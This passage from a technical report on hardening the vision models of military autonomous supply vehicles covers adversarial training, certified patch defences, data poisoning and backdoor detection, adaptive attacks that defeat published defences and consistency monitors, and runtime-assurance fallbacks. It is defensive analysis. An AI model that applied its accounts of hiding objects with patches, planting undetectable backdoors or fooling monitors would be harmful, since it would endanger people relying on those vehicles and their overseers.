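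A harder objection is that an opponent will use whatever attack works best. If that opponent makes one attempt to stop the vehicle, the relevant figure is the highest success rate among the available methods:

$$P_{\text{stop}} = \max(P_{\text{roadblock}}, P_{\text{patch}}, P_{\text{jamming}}, \dots)$$

Suppose a roadblock works half the time and a patch 30 per cent of the time. Halving the patch's success rate to 15 per cent would not make the vehicle safer, because the opponent would use the roadblock anyway. Halving the roadblock's success rate to 25 per cent would make the patch the opponent's best option, and only then would work on the detector help. Protecting equally against every attack would waste money wherever one method remains much easier than the others.

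However, the cheapest method can depend on how often the opponent uses it. Suppose a roadblock costs an opponent $500 each time, including the risk to the people who build it, while a pattern costs $40,000 to design and $100 to print and install each time. The pattern becomes cheaper after 100 uses, which an opponent could reach within days against a large fleet on regular routes. If the defender replaces the model before then and the pattern stops working, the roadblock remains cheaper.

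A roadblock's success rate also does not matter if the opponent wants the vehicles to keep moving, for example into an ambush.

An assessor therefore needs evidence good enough to compare the detector with the hull, though the detector doesn't have to be as hard to defeat. In the example, where to spend the next dollar depends on the 30 per cent figure for the patch. For a real vehicle, nobody can yet look up the equivalent figure or order a standard test to measure it.

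## Hardening the model itself

Developers can make a model harder to deceive by changing how they train it or how they use its answers. Most of the evidence comes from tests on photographs, not on vehicles. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviewed 237 papers, of which 115 were about defences. Only 33 of those 115 dealt specifically with autonomous systems.

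### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on images as the camera recorded them. Adversarial training first changes each image in the way that raises the loss most, within a set limit, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. This makes it a minimum-maximum problem:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

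Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ its correct label, $f_w$ the model with weights $w$, and $L$ the loss. $\delta$ is the set of changes to the pixel values, none larger than $\varepsilon$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images.

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so training programs approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a common method. The program first makes a small random change to the image, then takes ten steps to raise the loss. In each step, it calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value by 2/255 of the brightness range in the direction that raises the loss, and limits each value's total change to 8/255. It then makes the outer update, the usual small adjustment of the weights, using the changed image.

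The ten search steps make each training step take about nine times as long as an ordinary one. If a normal retraining of the supply vehicle's obstacle detector took two days, an adversarial one would take 18, which would leave little time for testing if updates are monthly.

Versions that need less computation search in a single step, and they can fail without any visible sign. In tests reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the simplest one-step method produced a model that got 84.89 per cent of ordinary images right but none under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The model had learned to resist only the one-step search. Three improved one-step methods got 36 to 42 per cent right under AutoAttack, but one of them also fell to zero when the limit rose from 8/255 to 10/255. A buyer who tests only on clean images would probably choose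 the first model, since it had the highest accuracy of the four on those images.

### The best scores on standard benchmarks

Researchers compare hardened image classifiers on a public leaderboard called RobustBench. Its main metric is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary models that had no adversarial training. The table shows the most robust model on each of three benchmarks.

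| Benchmark | Limit per pixel value | Robust accuracy | Same model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny images, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny images, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

These were the leading scores in July 2026, but the models behind them date from 2024, as does the leaderboard's newest entry. All three use *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in the internal values of a model that has already had adversarial training. Papers from 2026 report progress under their own conditions. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised a mid-sized model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 30.98 per cent with an earlier method to 36.20 per cent, still well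 below the leader. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy on all three benchmarks by using what image-generating models have learned about pictures.

Progress has slowed over the longer term. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that the best CIFAR-10 robustness score rose from 44 to 71 per cent in about six years. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent in 2024, using 300 million synthetic training images and more than 10²¹ operations. They predict that scores will level off near 90 per cent, and estimate that even matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors.

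Part of that ceiling comes from a flaw in the test. From a small study with human viewers, the team estimated that about a tenth of all attacked images had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a model could get a perfect score only by giving those images the wrong label.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is easier to measure. Where Bunzel could compare hardened and ordinary models of exactly the same design, the hardened ones scored 4 to 14 percentage points lower on average, depending on the benchmark. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) also found that ordinary training gave the best accuracy. The gap shrank as models grew, so the paper suggests that larger models with better training might close it. The supply vehicle's small computer limits how large a model it could run.

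The 75 per cent figure means that the best model still fails on one in four tiny photographs when no pixel value changes by more than about 3 per cent of the brightness range.

### From photographs to obstacle detectors

A detector is harder to protect than a classifier because it has to find objects as well as name them. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, trained several detectors on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. They then attacked the detectors with full knowledge of the models, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. The score, AP50, runs from 0 to 100 and counts a detection if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The figures below are for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, under the attack on its class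 labels.

| Version of the detector | AP50, clean images | AP50, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training, from ordinary pretrained weights | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| Adversarial training, from adversarially pretrained weights | 49.3 | 25.5 |
| The same, with a newer and larger backbone | 56.5 | 33.3 |

The backbone is the part of the network that turns an image into general features, before later parts draw and label the boxes. Starting from an adversarially trained backbone helped more than any change to the later parts. It also saved time, because a fast fine-tuning method then did about as well as full ten-step training, which took 20 times as long.

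Even so, the best version kept only about half of the ordinary detector's score. The detectors did worst on objects that are small in the image. On a stricter version of the score, those with the older backbone got 5 to 7 points on small objects under attack. For a moving vehicle, small objects are mostly distant, so the protection is weakest where the planner would have the most time to react.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the opponent attacks. Between the first and third rows, adversarial training costs 12.9 points on clean images and gains 25.4 points on attacked ones. If AP50 could simply be averaged, the hardened detector would come out ahead only when more than about a third of images were under attack:

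$$\frac{12.9}{12.9 + 25.4} \approx 0.34$$

The calculation is crude, but the result is much worse than the 7 per cent in the earlier invented example of the drawback of robustness.

Another drawback of public backbones is that the opponent can download them too. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone than between those with different ones, so an opponent who downloads the same hardened backbone as an army has a good substitute model for developing attacks.

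Developers can use patches in place of small pixel changes during training. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, did this with YOLOv10, a newer relative of the detector in Scaleout's drone. They optimised a patch that hid people from the detector, trained the detector on images containing that patch, optimised a new patch against the hardened detector, and repeated the cycle up to five times. The training barely affected ordinary performance, with average precision (here on a scale from 0 to 1) staying at 0.58 or 0.59.

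Adversarial training gave limited protection. Plain grey patches, which only cover part of a person, lowered the score to 0.52. In the simplest setting, optimised patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. Patches from later rounds did more damage than the first and transferred better to other detectors. Training on all earlier patches as well as the latest made the detectors more robust, but Bayer and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. They pasted the patches into image files, so the experiment did not test the effects of printing, distance or weather.

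Hardened detectors also do worse against attacks that differ from those in training. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes its own defence for driving, tested two adversarially trained detectors on stop signs with a semi-transparent overlay. One had been trained on stop signs with solid patches. The other had been trained on people with patches, and did noticeably worse. *LipSSD* (2026) warns of the same limit for new attacks and new model designs. This matters for the supply vehicle because its opponent would choose the pattern after the developers had chosen the training set.

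### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

Most attacks on a known model follow the slope of the loss, meaning how the loss changes as each pixel value changes. A defence can make this slope useless without making the model harder to fool. Standard attacks then fail, and the model looks robust until someone designs an adaptive attack that gets around the defence.

Many published defences have failed in this way. Some smooth, compress or otherwise clean the image before the model processes it. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) used AutoAttack to re-test several of these defences, which other researchers had already broken, and their accuracy fell to 0 per cent. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with a small extra network in front. Their accuracy was 80 to 90 per cent under a standard attack, although an attacker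 could break them completely. The paper also notes that even AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of some models.

In the detector study, Li and colleagues retested a defence called AARD, or RobustDet, which had a component that classified images as hostile or not and switched the detector's settings accordingly. The defence's published AP50 under attack was 41.5. When Li and colleagues ran the released code and model at the same attack strength but changed the pixel values in smaller steps, the score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of a detector with no defence. The component recognised only large changes, so it missed a series of small ones.

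AARD scored 75.4 on clean images, compared with 76.2 for the undefended detector and about 55 for two competing defences. High protection with almost no loss of accuracy should have prompted more tests. Three years after the re-test first appeared, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still lists AARD's higher scores as an advantage over those two defences. An assessor can't assume that a supplier's literature review includes such corrections.

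Some defences, such as MeanSparse, hold up better. Its developers designed an attack specifically to bypass it. On a small model, this attack lowered accuracy more than the standard attack did, but much of the improvement from MeanSparse remained. This is better evidence than a standard attack provides, but the same people built the defence and the attack, and developers have little incentive to spend months breaking a product that already looks good.

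### A guarantee against small changes

Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Randomised smoothing is the most general method. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise masks small deliberate changes to the image, so they can alter only a limited share of the answers.

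The guaranteed limit is the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where:

- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, with black as 0 and full brightness as 1.
- $p_A$ is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy.
- $p_B$ is the same probability for the runner-up.
- $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ about −1.28.
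- $R$ is a distance between images: square every pixel change, add up the squares and take the square root.

With $\sigma$ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If the total change is smaller than that, the answer stays the same. The software has to estimate the two probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee typically has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

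A radius of 0.64 is very small for a camera image. A 640 by 640 colour image has 1.23 million values, and a change of that size spread evenly over them would alter each by about a seventh of one step on a 255-step brightness scale. Even a change confined to one colour value couldn't take it from zero to full brightness, which would require a radius of 1.

A 32 by 32 colour patch has 3,072 values, so it can change the image by up to √3072, or about 55, which is more than 80 times the radius. The certificate therefore does not cover such patches. Covering one with the same vote shares would require noise with a standard deviation of about 43, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that much noise would obliterate the image.

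More noise enlarges the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this form of the result in 2019 and certified correct classifications for 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5.

Certifying each image took 100,000 noisy copies. At 30 milliseconds each, processing them one after another would take 50 minutes. A vehicle could use 100 copies for a weaker guarantee, but these would still take three seconds, in which the supply vehicle travels 10 m. Processing copies in parallel would help if the computer had spare capacity. Smoothing could still suit images that analysts examine at a base, where an intruder might alter the files slightly and nobody needs an answer within a second.

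### Voting over partial views

Certified patch defence shows the model many partial views of an image. Because the patch covers only part of the image, it appears in only some of the views.

Take an image 224 pixels wide. The software shows the model a vertical band 19 pixels wide and blanks out the rest, then asks for a class. It repeats this with the band starting at each of the 224 columns, wrapping round at the edge, and counts the votes. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most

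$$32 + 19 - 1 = 50$$

of these bands. The other 174 votes come from views without a trace of the patch, so it can't affect them.

In the worst case, all 50 corrupted votes move from the right answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 100, so a patch cannot overturn a lead of more than 100. Suppose the terrain classifier gives 170 votes for soft ground, 30 for firm ground and 24 for the other classes. The lead is 140, so soft ground would still win by 120 votes to 80 after the worst possible patch. With 150 votes to 60, the lead is only 90, and a patch could make firm ground win by 110 to 100.

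This method comes closer to an armour plate rating than any other method for learned components, because it specifies a threat and anyone can check the arithmetic. The threat is a patch up to 32 pixels wide and of any height, whatever its pattern and whether or not the opponent has a copy of the model.

But the limit is in pixels, and a roadside patch fills more of them as the vehicle approaches. If the supply vehicle scales its camera image down from 640 to 224 pixels across, a poster 1 m wide fills 32 pixels at about 11 m and exceeds the limit at any shorter distance. At 3.7 m it fills 94 pixels and could corrupt half the votes, so no lead would be large enough. The vehicle would therefore have to rely on its earlier decisions for the last 11 m, which it covers in just over three seconds. Two separate posters of 32 pixels each could corrupt 100 votes, and the lead of 140 would no longer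 be enough.

The guarantee also covers only whether a patch can change the answer, not whether the answer is correct. If the classifier mistakes a frozen bog for firm ground in 200 of 224 bands, the wrong answer is still certified, because a patch can't change it.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified safe, is therefore the figure to ask for. PatchCleanser hides parts of the image with masks in two rounds instead of showing narrow bands. Xiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that its certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 62.1 per cent against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image (32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image). Its ordinary accuracy was 83.9 per cent.

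Running time is a problem again, because processing 224 views at 30 milliseconds each takes 6.7 seconds. Some network designs can skip the blank parts of each view and run much faster.

Certificates for obstacle detectors are less developed. Li and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such certificates worked only for very small pixel changes, and *LipSSD* still described the field as being at an early stage in July 2026. The ObjectSeeker defence handles patch attacks on detectors by covering parts of the image and pooling the detections, but in the *AdROD* tests it was less effective when the patch overlapped the object. That is a serious weakness for the supply vehicle, because an opponent would naturally put the patch on the object they want to hide.

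### Cleaning training data and finding backdoors

None of these methods helps much if the model learned something harmful in training. Developers can look for poisoned images before training, or for a backdoor in the finished model.

Filters look for images that a partly trained network processes in an unusual way. If poisoned pictures of soft ground are labelled "firm", the network has to rely on the trigger to reach that answer, and this leaves a trace in its internal values. In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry described a filter that finds the direction in which these values vary most within each class, then discards the images farthest out along it. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, filtering and retraining cut a backdoor's success rate on images with the trigger from about 90 per cent to under 2 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The filter needed an estimate of how many images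 the attacker had poisoned, which a real defender would have to guess.

Filtering can also discard good images. If a training set of 20,000 images contains 180 poisoned ones, a filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the rest will leave 9 poisoned images and discard 991 good ones. As with unusual contributions in federated training, rare but genuine images, such as those of snow, are the most likely to be discarded.

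Attackers can adapt to these filters too. Tan and Shokri showed in 2019 that an attacker who controls training can train the network to process poisoned images much like clean ones, which defeated several detectors of this kind. Later work had similar success by changing only the data. A clean result from a filter therefore rules out careless poisoning, but not poisoning by an opponent who knows which filter the developers use.

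One well-known method for scanning a finished model searches, class by class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, someone may have planted a shortcut to it. The method is better suited to small, fixed triggers such as a sticker than to the traffic cones, mugs and delivery riders in recent experiments, which vary in size, position and appearance.

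Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's answers would reveal. For some simple kinds of model, inspecting the weights doesn't help either. Planting such a backdoor takes far more skill than mislabelling images, but because it is possible, scanning a model can't replace controlling who trains it.

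Voting can also provide a guarantee against poisoned data. Developers split the training images into separate groups, train one model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned image can corrupt only one model, so 180 of them can shift the winning answer's lead by at most 360 votes. To withstand that, the vehicle would need at least 361 models, each trained on only about 55 of the 20,000 images. Models trained on so few images would hardly recognise anything, so the method makes sense against a handful of poisoned images but not against 180.

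### What GARD set out to do

DARPA launched its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019, when most defences dealt with one known attack at a time. The programme aimed to develop a theory of what makes a model open to deception, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests to compare those defences.

GARD's tests were its most useful product. Its teams built Armory, a platform that runs the same attacks on different defences under the same conditions, and extended the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started. They also compiled APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. DARPA made these public in 2021, and by 2024 it was giving results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Shared tools make an error like AARD's easier to catch, because anyone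 can repeat the evaluation with a stronger attack.

GARD did not produce the general defence it was meant to deliver. Seven years after its launch, training detectors on adversarial patches still fails to protect them against new patches, and robustness certificates for detectors are still immature. GARD also set no passing score, so a programme office can test its detector with Armory but has no agreed score to compare the result with. DARPA's later SABER programme instead examines attacks on complete systems in operational conditions.

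### Choosing methods for the supply vehicle

The terrain classifier is the best candidate for a certificate, because it chooses among only four classes and the ground changes slowly at 12 km/h. Developers could run the band vote on one image every few seconds and use the ordinary classifier for the rest. For the obstacle detector, the most practical measures are to use an adversarially pretrained backbone and to include adversarial patches in every retraining. These measures lower the success rate of some attacks, but developers would have to measure the reduction on the vehicle's own images. Cross-checks with lidar and other sensors have to catch many of the remaining attacks.

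| Method | Attack covered | Strength of evidence | Cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on small pixel changes | Slight changes to the whole image, which need access to the software | Strong for classifiers; fair for detectors, from tests on image files | About 13 points of AP50 on clean images; up to nine times the computation per training step | Patches, mirrors, heat sources; distant obstacles |
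| Adversarial training on patches | Patches like those in training | Fair: repeated attacks with full knowledge, but only in edited images | Almost no ordinary accuracy; a new round for each new type of patch | Patches designed against the hardened detector |
| Cleaning the image before use | Weak or careless attacks | Poor: stronger attacks reduced several methods to zero | Small | Any attacker who knows about the cleaning step |
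| Randomised smoothing | Any change within a very small total | Mathematical guarantee, mainly for classifiers | 100 or more runs per image; accuracy lost to noise | Every visible patch |
| Voting over partial views | One patch up to a stated width in pixels | Mathematical guarantee for the terrain classifier; immature for the obstacle detector | Up to 224 runs per image; some ordinary accuracy | Patches that are close, wide or in several places; ordinary mistakes |
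| Filtering the training data | Poisoned images that the network processes unusually | Good against simple poisoning; poor against adaptive attackers | Loss of rare but genuine images, such as snow | Poisoning designed to blend in; tampered pretrained weights |
| Scanning the model for triggers | Small, fixed triggers | Mixed, mostly from image classifiers | Access to the weights; a new scan after each update | Everyday objects as triggers; backdoors by a skilled trainer |

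## Protecting the system around the model

A hardened model will still make mistakes, so the rest of the vehicle has to limit the harm. An engineer would start with measurements that don't pass through the model, then add software that checks the model's output against them and a simpler controller that can take over. Speed limits and human confirmation reduce the harm from errors those safeguards miss. The model file also needs protection against tampering and theft.

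### Independent sensors

The pinhole camera formula estimates distance by multiplying focal length by an object's real height and dividing by its height in the image, so a false image height gives a false distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall who fills 170 pixels is 10 m away. If a deceptive pattern shrinks the detector's box to 85 pixels, the estimate becomes 20 m. A laser rangefinder aimed at the same person still measures 10 m because it times a pulse of light, so comparing the two distances reveals the error. This check could have detected the shrunken boxes in the FlyTrap experiments.

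The check must tolerate ordinary errors. If it allows 20 per cent, it will miss a pattern that shrinks the box only to 145 pixels, which gives a distance of 11.7 m. A mismatch also doesn't prove an attack. A soldier who crouches to half his height fills 85 pixels at 10 m too, and the laser may hit a branch in front of him. Whatever the cause of a mismatch, the planner should therefore use the shorter distance and slow down.

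If a pattern hides the person completely, the detector produces no box to check. The supply vehicle therefore also needs to treat anything the lidar measures as tall enough to matter as an obstacle, even if the detector reports nothing. A 16-layer lidar weighs less than 1 kg and draws about 8 W, which is negligible for a vehicle carrying 500 kg but a large burden for a small attack drone.

### Checks against motion and maps

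The vehicle's own movement provides another check on the camera's distance estimates. At 12 km/h the vehicle covers 3.3 m every second, so a stationary object ahead should get 3.3 m closer. If deception doubles the estimates, then as the true distance falls from 10 m to 6.7 m, the estimate falls from 20 m to 13.3 m, twice as far as the vehicle has travelled. A person running towards the vehicle at 3.3 m/s would produce the same drop, so the check works only for objects that can't move, such as rocks.

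Software can also compare an object's label with its movement. *That person moves like a car*, a 2023 paper listed in the 2025 *SoK*, uses this comparison to detect misclassification attacks.

Maps are most useful for checking the terrain classifier, because a bog and a meadow may appear equally flat in lidar data. If the survey marked an area as marsh, the planner can reject a "firm" label there. Standing water is level, so a "water" label on a ten-degree slope must be wrong. Tracks that turn much faster than the vehicle moves suggest soft ground, but only after the vehicle has driven onto it.

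Map checks depend on an accurate position. If a spoofer has shifted the vehicle's reported position by 60 m, the planner will check the classifier's output against the wrong piece of ground. Rain and shelling also make surveys out of date.

### When one attack deceives several sensors

Two sensors can fail together if both respond to the same property of an object. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes several published cases. One patch hid people from visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time, and other researchers used 3D-printed objects against cameras and lidar together. In a "frustum" attack, false lidar points line up with an object in the camera image, so the data from the two sensors seem consistent. Researchers tested this attack on eight models, five of which combined camera and lidar data. It could also defeat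 the range check if the lidar supplied the second distance.

There is little evidence on how practical such attacks are. The 2026 *SoK* (not the 2025 review with the same short title) found that only 7 of 48 studies attacked combined sensors, and even fewer deceived several sensors at once. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. The review's own demonstration added pictures of pedestrians and matching lidar points to recorded driving data, which produced high-confidence detections of pedestrians who weren't there. A real attacker would need a line of sight to the vehicle, rough knowledge of how its sensors are mounted, and two signals aligned to within tens of milliseconds.

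The review also criticises researchers who recommend adding sensors without testing the combination against the attack in question. For the supply vehicle, radar would add more independence than a second camera because it does not detect printed patterns.

### Monitors that look for inconsistency

An anomaly monitor checks for signs that a model's output is unreliable. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* runs two models on the same image. An object detector draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation model outlines them pixel by pixel. The monitor counts how many boxes and outlines match in position and label, then converts the count into a score from 0 to 1. For one pair of models, ordinary street images averaged 0.91, and attacks on either model alone cut the average to 0.1 or less.

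With the best pairs, a randomly chosen attacked image scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers then designed an adaptive attack that fooled both models into making matching errors. The attack left both models nearly useless, raised the average score to 0.52 and reduced the 99.9 per cent figure to 95 per cent. The monitor still worked fairly well, but the team that built it also designed the attack.

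Most of the tests changed pixels across whole image files, and weaker changes were harder to detect. The only physical test used a patch aimed at traffic-sign detection. The two models take up 350 MB, over 30 times as much as the small detector in Scaleout's drone. They process 20 images a second, so the supply vehicle travels 17 cm between images.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the delay. An hour's drive produces 72,000 images, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would cause 72 alarms. If each alarm stopped the vehicle for 30 seconds, the vehicle would lose 36 minutes, more than its 30 minutes of slack. Requiring five alarms in a row would remove most isolated errors and add about a quarter of a second to the delay. This wouldn't help in fog, which can affect thousands of images in succession.

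### A trusted controller in reserve

In runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted controller takes over when the learned one leaves a safe range. The best-known design is called Simplex. In each cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor checks the vehicle's speed, position and distance from obstacles, using sensors and code that engineers trust.
3. If the trusted controller could still recover from the resulting situation, a switch passes the command to the motors.
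4. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the trusted controller.
5. Once the vehicle is well within its limits, the switch may return control to the learned controller.

The supply vehicle's planner is hand-written, but its decisions depend on learned perception, so both belong on the untrusted side.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the trusted controller doesn't have to do everything the learned one can. The Boeing 777 uses a similar principle without a learned component. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that the 777's main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

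For the supply vehicle, a simple switching rule is to brake when the nearest obstacle is closer than

$$d_{\text{switch}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

where $v$ is speed, $t$ the reaction time, $a$ the braking deceleration and $m$ a safety margin. At 3.3 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s, braking of 2 m/s² and a margin of 1 m, the distance is 4.8 m. If mud halves the braking, it rises to 7.6 m. The monitor has to assume mud everywhere, because the terrain classifier that would tell it otherwise is one of the components it is guarding against.

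Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system on a small wheeled rover. The monitor's only input was three distances taken from the lidar, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the monitor capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person cleared it to continue. The team chose the switching distances by experiment and checked them by driving the rover at an obstacle at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s.

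When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the neural network's speed commands. The monitor limited them near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

These tests provide little evidence about deceptive images, because the neural network steered using three lidar distances and the camera only read a marker at the end of the course. The monitor used the same three distances, so false lidar readings could have misled both it and the network.

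The rover's design is more convincing as protection against intruders. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual ones, separated the network and its internet connection from the monitor and motor commands. Over 99 per cent of messages between the two sides took 10 microseconds or less. The trusted side used two of the four processor cores, and the team left power consumption for later work.

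Tor could use a similar monitor if its separate low-level computer checked each drive command before obeying it.

Nesti and colleagues also balanced an inverted pendulum, which needs a correction every 4 milliseconds. The slowest cycle through the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds, so a larger network would have missed the deadline. Fast-reacting drones could face the same problem. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) proposes a similar switch to a trusted controller for drones, but that controller has to keep the drone flying.

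### Proving the fallback and handing control back

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to make the fallback trustworthy. In one, engineers verify the monitor, switch and backup controller before use. In the other, the software checks the backup's plan while the vehicle is moving. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses the second approach. The vehicle carries out a new command only if a safe backup plan would still exist afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed the check.

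In a case study of simulated F-16s, this method provably prevented collisions between aircraft controlled by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. Such a proof covers movement but not perception, so if the supply vehicle's sensors miss a rock, a plan that leads into it can still pass the check.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over. That is no use to a supply vehicle whose backup can only crawl or stop. Their version returns control to the neural network and retrains it after unsafe commands. Retraining during a mission would let an opponent who can trigger the backup influence the model, so the supply vehicle should instead save recordings of those commands for engineers to inspect.

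The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends runtime assurance, mainly to make tests safer. It warns that runtime assurance adds complexity, computing load and verification work, and calls defining the safety boundary a significant challenge.

That boundary is harder to define on broken ground than in a corridor. The supply vehicle's trusted lidar routine registers tall grass as an obstacle and a bog as clear ground. Runtime assurance can therefore stop the vehicle from hitting a solid object that the detector has missed, but not from driving into a bog that the terrain classifier has labelled safe, which is the classifier's most dangerous mistake.

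### False alarms and dangerous stops

An opponent can exploit any rule that stops the vehicle. A sheet of cardboard may be enough to trigger a stop, as may a mirror that makes the camera and lidar disagree. Repeated short stops, like repeated computer restarts, can use up the supply vehicle's slack. If the vehicle also needs an operator's approval to resume, one stop combined with jamming can end the mission, much as a false emergency stop immobilised Tor.

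Less sensitive rules cause fewer stops but give less protection. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have triggered many false stops in a corridor about 2 m wide.

The vehicle also needs safer options than halting in the open. It could reverse along its own tracks to the last cover it passed, since that ground has just carried its weight. Backing up 50 m at 6 km/h takes 30 seconds. The vehicle would need a rear-facing lidar, and an opponent who expected it to reverse could mine the track. If the same place triggers a second alarm, the planner could mark it as hostile and choose another surveyed route.

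### Limits on speed and authority

Halving the speed to 6 km/h cuts the switching distance from 4.8 m to 2.2 m but adds five minutes to each kilometre. The supply vehicle has enough slack in its schedule to drive only 6 of its 12 km at that speed. It should therefore slow down only where sensors disagree or other vehicles have had trouble.

Limiting the authority of learned components takes less time. The planner could let them add restrictions but not remove any. The terrain classifier could then rule out ground that the map marks as firm, but couldn't approve a route through a mapped marsh. The obstacle detector could add an obstacle, but couldn't delete one that lidar had measured. A deceptive pattern could still make the vehicle stop or detour, but couldn't lead it into a mapped marsh.

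The vehicle needs an exception for tall grass, or it would keep stopping. But if the camera can override a lidar return by classifying an object as vegetation, an opponent can try to disguise a rock as grass. The vehicle could drive through apparent vegetation at 2 km/h, with a contact switch on its bumper that stops it if it hits something solid.

### Human confirmation

When the radio works, the vehicle can send an operator a still image and the lidar outline and ask whether to proceed. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the 30 minutes of slack allow at most 60 questions. Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between a system and its operator can cause dangerous failures. An operator who has dismissed 50 false alarms may dismiss the next one without looking properly.

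If no answer arrives, the vehicle should take a detour or slow down. If silence counted as permission to proceed, an opponent could get that permission by jamming the link.

### Signed models and traceable data

A digital signature lets the vehicle check that it is running the approved model. The developer signs the model file's hash with a secret key kept away from the vehicles. Each vehicle holds a matching public key that can verify signatures but can't create them. An intruder who replaces the model can also replace a hash stored beside it, but can't produce a valid signature. Checking a 10 MB model at start-up takes a fraction of a second.

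The signature should also cover camera calibration, confidence thresholds and configuration files, since changes to any of these can alter the vehicle's behaviour. If the check fails, the vehicle needs a fallback model, such as a signed copy in read-only storage. A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't rule out a backdoor added before signing.

An older model also has a valid signature, so an intruder could reinstall one with a known weakness. A version counter that only goes up prevents this, but it also prevents the army from returning to an earlier version when an update turns out to be poisoned. Developers can restore the earlier model by signing it again under a higher version number.

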